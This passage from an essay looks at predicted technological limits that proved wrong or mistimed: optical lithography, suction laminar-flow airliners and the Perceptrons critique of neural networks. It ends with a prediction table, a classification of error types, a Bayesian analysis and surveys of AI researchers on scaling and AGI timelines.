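*NA*, the numerical aperture, is a measure of the size of the lens, and *k₁* depends on the lens, the resist and the rest of the process. Machines of the late 1970s used light with a wavelength of 0.436 micrometres. Experts believed that *NA* could not go much above 0.167 and that *k₁* was about 1, so the smallest feature would be 2.6 micrometres. They also thought wavelengths below 0.24 micrometres would be hard to use, so the final limit would be about 1.44 micrometres. They expected machines that used X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

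A larger lens seemed to be no help because it reduces the depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA².

Chipmakers wanted this depth to be at least three times the resolution. With *k₁* at 1, that requires an *NA* of no more than 0.5/3, or 0.167, whatever the wavelength. The machines then in use focused light with mirrors, which separately made it very difficult to exceed 0.167.

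Both soon failed. From 1978 manufacturers introduced machines with glass lenses, which could be much larger, and Nikon and Canon repeatedly improved their lens designs. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus only about equal to the resolution, which allows an *NA* of 0.5. Better resists and process control lowered *k₁* to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With an *NA* of 0.5, a *k₁* of 0.5 and the same wavelength of 0.24 micrometres, the limit is 0.24 micrometres, a sixth of the original prediction.

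By 1994 experts predicted a new limit of about 0.2 micrometres and expected optical lithography to lose its lead within three or four years. But *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?* (Hogan, 2002) reported that optical machines were routinely printing narrower lines. Griff Resor, writing in a trade magazine, described an industry roadmap that started from 0.25-micrometre features and projected six more years of optical lithography, with two more generations at 0.15 and 0.13 micrometres. The roadmap "didn't last long", he wrote. The 1999 roadmap listed up to five technologies for the next step and seven for the one after. Semiconductor Digest's *So many options, so little time* complained that it still left out much of what engineers could do with ordinary optics.

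The most advanced machines of this kind use light of 193 nanometres (0.193 micrometres) and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises *NA* to 1.35. *k₁* cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, so the limit is 36 nanometres, 40 times smaller than the limit predicted in 1977. Nearly all of this improvement came from the two numbers engineers had treated as fixed, *NA* (a factor of 8) and *k₁* (a factor of 4). The shorter wavelength, from which they had expected any further progress to come, contributed a factor of only 1.2.

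Optical lithography eventually needed a successor for the finest features. In about 2019, more than 40 years after the first prediction, chipmakers began mass production with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. They still use longer wavelengths for many layers of a chip.

Acting on the early predictions, IBM alone invested over a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 an X-ray machine had to reach about 0.1 to be worth buying. The masks were also fragile and had to be the same size as the final pattern, whereas optical masks could be five times larger. SemiWiki attributes the failure of X-ray lithography mostly to the false assumption that optical lithography could not print features smaller than 0.25 micrometres. Electron beams had already drawn lines narrower than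 0.1 micrometres in 1960, according to the engineer Fabian Pease, but they were too slow for mass production. Pease's rule of thumb is that a new technology must be ten times better to displace an old one, although the jet airliner succeeded with a much smaller advantage.

Henderson thinks years of small improvements led engineers to mistake the current performance of lenses and resists for an absolute limit. She points out that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have presented the change as a predictable result of the Rayleigh criterion. Her own case has the opposite bias, since the failed predictions are what make lithography interesting.

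### The laminar-flow airliner

Friction drags a thin layer of air along with the surface of a wing. This boundary layer can be laminar, moving in smooth sheets, or turbulent, with mixing that greatly increases friction. The flow over an ordinary airliner soon becomes turbulent, and overcoming the resulting drag takes about half the fuel. Griffith's aerofoil theory had already improved the prospects of the gas turbine when, in 1936, he and his colleague F. W. Meredith proposed sucking the boundary layer in through a perforated surface. They calculated that this could ideally save five sixths of the power lost to skin friction.

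*The green airliner that never was* (Spinardi, 2020) describes the British attempts to build a laminar-flow airliner. In 1953 the manufacturer Handley Page kept the flow laminar from front to back over a test section of a jet fighter's wing. Swept wings then raised doubts, because sweep makes the flow less stable near the leading edge. But later work suggested that a wing swept back 40 degrees would need only about 50 per cent more suction than a straight one.

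Handley Page predicted that suction would raise the maximum range of its small HP 113 of 1958 from 3,870 to over 6,300 miles. For the HP 117 of 1960, a flying wing (an aircraft without a separate fuselage), the company expected direct operating costs at least 50 per cent lower than those of existing transatlantic airliners. Its 1959 study of a conventional airliner with suction made a more modest prediction, a saving of 16.3 per cent between London and New York under the study's most adverse assumptions.

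Nobody built any of these aircraft. The Ministry of Supply could not find the £3 million needed to build and test the HP 113, and a 1966 proposal to convert an existing business jet for £4 million also failed. Spinardi describes a catch-22 in which the government would pay for an operational aircraft only if one had already shown that suction worked in service. The government's advisers said that without experience of suction in service, figures for manufacturing and maintenance were "purely arbitrary estimates".

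Meanwhile, ordinary airliners improved. In 1967 the Royal Aircraft Establishment compared a laminar-flow airliner using 1960 technology with a conventional one expected in 1975. The conventional aircraft performed better over any distance airlines were likely to want. The comparison was partly unfair, since a laminar-flow aircraft could have used newer engines too. But better engines also made suction less valuable, because the same percentage saving amounts to less fuel on an aircraft that burns less. The advisers estimated that the range at which suction would become worthwhile had risen from about 3,500 to 5,500 miles. The government saw no need for aircraft with a range of 5,000 miles or more.

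Reliability was another problem. Insects on the leading edge can make the flow turbulent, and Handley Page's engineers fired live flies at a bomber's wing to see whether the remains would wear off in flight. If suction reduced fuel use by 30 per cent, an aircraft that lost its laminar flow soon after take-off would burn 43 per cent more fuel than planned. Carrying enough fuel for that possibility would reduce the saving.

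American tests in the 1960s achieved laminar flow over 95 per cent of the treated surfaces of an experimental aircraft, the X-21. NASA flew a partial system from 1983 to 1987, and it never delayed a departure. Boeing then put a simpler version on the tail of the 787-9, and in 2014 FlightGlobal expected it to become standard on future Boeing aircraft. Norris reports in *Boeing Ditches Drag-Reduction System For 777X* that Boeing later dropped it from the 777X because the drag reduction did not justify it.

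The theory correctly identified a large loss in conventional aircraft and a way to reduce it, but it could not show that an airline would save money. Nobody has operated an airliner with suction over most of its wings, so the history also doesn't show that such an airliner would have been bad.

Carbon fibre had a similar delay but a better result. In 1981 a production engineer predicted that aircraft would be more than half composite material by the end of the 1990s, and the Dutch manufacturer Fokker promised such an airliner for 1992. By 2000 no airliner was more than 20 per cent composite. Workers make the material and the component in one process, so a much larger part is effectively a new material. In 2009 ground tests of the Boeing 787 revealed a structural weakness that Boeing's computer models had not predicted. The 787 entered service in 2011 as the first airliner with a carbon-fibre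 fuselage and wings.

### Perceptrons

A perceptron is an early kind of neural network. It multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert investigated what a perceptron could compute.

The best-known example is "exclusive or", for which the answer should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the answer must be 0, so *t* cannot be negative. When only one input is 1, the answer must be 1, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. Because *t* is not negative, *a* + *b* must then also be greater than *t*. But when both inputs are 1, the answer must be 0, so *a* + *b* must be no greater than *t*. No choice of weights and threshold can meet all these conditions.

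The book's main theorems concern a stronger machine, in which fixed detectors first examine parts of an image and the perceptron then takes a weighted sum of their outputs. Suppose each detector examines at most *k* of the image's *N* points, and the machine must determine whether the number of black points is odd. Rearranging the points does not change the right answer, so one can average the weights over all rearrangements. The weighted sum is then a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the number of black points. It must cross the threshold each time that number goes up by one, or *N* times in all. A polynomial of degree *k* can do so at most *k* times, so at least one detector must examine the whole image. Minsky and Papert also proved that if each detector is limited to a fixed number of points, the machine cannot determine whether a figure is connected once the image is large enough.

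These theorems are still correct, but they do not apply to networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Such a network can compute "exclusive or" with two intermediate units. One responds when at least one input is 1, the other responds when both are, and the output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. In 1969 researchers could set such weights by hand but had no efficient way to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be unproductive, but they presented this as an intuitive judgement for others to test.

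Many readers took it as a settled result. The university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* describe how a proof about single-layer perceptrons became the belief that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert (1988) objected to the standard history, comparing it to a fairy tale in which he had been given a role. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran links the belief to the rise of symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols instead of trained networks. Researchers were establishing symbolic AI in the 1960s, and Olazaran argues that the official reading of the book helped justify their claim to money and authority. Researchers' own opinions varied much more.

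In *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, Olazaran (1993) calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", Hughes's term for a component that holds back a whole system. Backpropagation removed this obstacle. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight causes a small change in the output. The training program can then work backwards from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how to adjust each weight. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way could learn "exclusive or" and the odd-or-even problem. Today's language models use the same basic method.

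Seventeen years passed between the book and that demonstration, partly because of the book and partly because computers were slow and data was scarce. The belief in a limit probably helped to sustain itself, because few people look for a way to train machines they think are useless.

### The predictions compared

The table includes the main predictions about engines, aircraft, chips and deep learning that had a date, a threshold or a measurable result. It leaves out claims such as LeCun's that language models are a dead end, because it is hard to say when such a claim would have failed.

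| Prediction | Main assumption | Date or threshold | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propellers fail near the speed of sound (engineers, about 1918) | Thick blades | Tip Mach number about 1 | Thin blades worked beyond it, with losses | Movable assumption |
| Air separates from blades because it can bear only limited shear (de Bothezat, about 1918) | Shear causes the loss | A critical speed | Compressibility was the cause | Wrong physics |
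| Jets need four times a propeller's fuel (Buckingham, 1922) | Piston-driven compressor | 250 mph | The turbojet used a turbine and flew faster | Movable assumption |
| Aircraft will reach Mach 0.8 with a new kind of engine (French document, 1924) | Rapid progress | 1930 | Jets did so in the 1940s | Wrong date |
| Turbojets will outperform piston engines (Whittle, 1935) | Compressor 80% efficient, turbine 75% | 500 mph at high altitude | Jets passed 500 mph in the 1940s | None |
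| Gas turbines are too heavy for aircraft (attributed to a US committee, 1940) | Weights suited to ships | 13–15 pounds per horsepower | A jet had already flown | Movable assumption |
| A large piston engine gives no net thrust (Schelp, 1943) | Ideally smooth housing | 846 km/h | The piston record is 855 km/h | None |
| Semiconductors will soon stop improving (physicists, 1970s) | Few improvements left | Within years | They kept improving | Movable assumption |
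| Optical lithography stops (experts, 1977) | Small lenses, *k₁* of 1 | 1.44 micrometres, 1980s | Passed in the 1980s | Movable assumption |
| Optical lithography stops (experts, 1994) | Little further gain from lenses and resists | 0.2 micrometres, 1997–98 | Passed by 2002 | Movable assumption |
| Laminar-flow airliners halve operating costs (Handley Page, 1960) | Suction is cheap and reliable | Long routes | Nobody built one | No better alternative |
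| Aircraft will be over half composite (production engineer, 1981) | Easy manufacture | End of the 1990s | Boeing 787, 2011 | Wrong date |
| Propfans use 15–30% less fuel (NASA, 1982) | Fuel stays expensive | Mach 0.8 | Flew, but airlines did not buy them | No better alternative |
| Neural networks are a dead end (readers of *Perceptrons*, after 1969) | One trainable layer | Simple tasks such as "exclusive or" | Multilayer networks learned them by 1986 | Movable assumption |
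| High-quality text runs out (Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) | Little use of web text or repetition | 2023–2025 | Training continued | Movable assumption |
| Growth in training compute slows (Lohn and Musser, 2022) | Costs become too high | 2024–2025 | It had already slowed | None |
| Usable human text runs out (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) | 300 trillion tokens | 2026–2032 | Open | – |
| A 5% ImageNet error costs $100 billion (Thompson and colleagues, 2020) | Past models predict future costs | 5% error | Open, and faulty labels make the target doubtful | – |
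| AI progress slows appreciably (Ord) | Reinforcement learning becomes expensive | 2027 onwards | Open | – |
| Open fans save over 20% of fuel (CFM) | The saving survives installation | Late 2030s | Open | – |

Of the sixteen predictions with a known outcome, three were about right and eight failed because they treated something as fixed that could be changed. These numbers should not be read as a success rate, because the two lithography predictions are closely related, some classifications are debatable, and the cases are not a random sample.

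### Four kinds of error

Wrong physics is the rarest error in the table. The only clear example is De Bothezat's explanation of the flow over propeller blades, though he was right that the blades lost efficiency. People who predict limits usually start from a well-tested theory, so checking only the theory will miss most mistakes.

A design assumption that can change is much more common. The calculation combines a law of nature with a number that describes current equipment, and the result looks as certain as the law. Forecasters can test such a limit by changing each of these numbers and seeing how far the limit moves. Bramson did this when he recalculated Whittle's engine with components that were only 60 per cent efficient. The lithography experts could have done the same with *NA* and *k₁*. For training text, the numbers to vary are the share of web pages worth using and how many times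 a model can learn from the same page.

Even when engineers can raise a predicted limit by changing an assumption behind it, the old technology may still be replaced. Thin blades raised the propeller's speed limit, but designers of fast aircraft still switched to jets because the limit was close to the speeds that air forces wanted. In lithography, by contrast, engineers had room for a 40-fold improvement.

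A prediction that gets the limit right but the date wrong can cost a company almost as much as a false one. Optical lithography had a real limit, but a company that built X-ray machines because it expected that limit in the 1980s could not wait until 2019. When a technology reaches its limit depends on money, demand and manufacturing, which the physical theory doesn't cover.

Finally, the limit may be real even when no available alternative is better overall. Turbulent air still wastes fuel on every airliner. Propfans burned less fuel than turbofans, but airlines also had to consider maintenance, noise and the price of a new aircraft. The test for a presumptive anomaly therefore requires a calculated alternative, and the calculation should include the expense and other drawbacks for users.

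### How much a predicted limit should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much to revise a probability after new evidence. Suppose someone gives a technology a 10 per cent chance of losing its leading position within ten years, and then learns of a credible prediction that it is near a limit. Suppose also that such predictions precede 70 per cent of real replacements, but also appear for 40 per cent of technologies that keep their position. The new probability is

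(0.10 × 0.7) / (0.10 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.4) = 0.07 / 0.43 = 16 per cent.

The prediction is worth taking into account, but replacement is still unlikely. The inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has counted how often experts predict limits for technologies that survive. That second figure matters most:

| Share of surviving technologies with such a prediction | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% |
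|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 43% |
| 20% | 28% | 60% |
| 10% | 44% | 75% |

A prediction should therefore count for more if people rarely make that kind of prediction by mistake. Mistaken predictions that name a tested theory, a point of failure and a calculated alternative are probably rarer than mistaken general warnings. Repeated predictions add little evidence if they all rely on the same assumptions, as the lithography experts' predictions did.

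Selective reporting can make predictions look more reliable than they are. With the same numbers, 100 of 1,000 technologies would be replaced, 70 of them after a prediction. Of the other 900, 360 would have a prediction that failed, so 70 of the 430 predictions, or 16 per cent, would come true. If historians wrote about all 70 successes but only a tenth of the failures, 66 per cent of the 106 cases readers saw would be successes.

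### What AI researchers expect from scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey with 475 respondents. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 76 per cent of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two thirds of all respondents worked at universities, and just over half were in North America. They chose to take part, so the result may not represent AI researchers in general.

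Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as AGI, and about whether "current approaches" include reinforcement learning or only larger models trained on more text. Even if their answer is right, scaling could remain useful for years. An engineer in 1930 could have doubted that propellers would ever drive an airliner at the speed of sound and still expected propellers to improve.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records about when AGI would arrive (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May, the experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median estimate of the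 year was 2050, and the forecasters' was 2047. These answers do not show whether experts expect present methods to be enough, because a respondent could choose 2050 expecting scaling to succeed slowly, or expecting it to fail and researchers to need time to find a new method.
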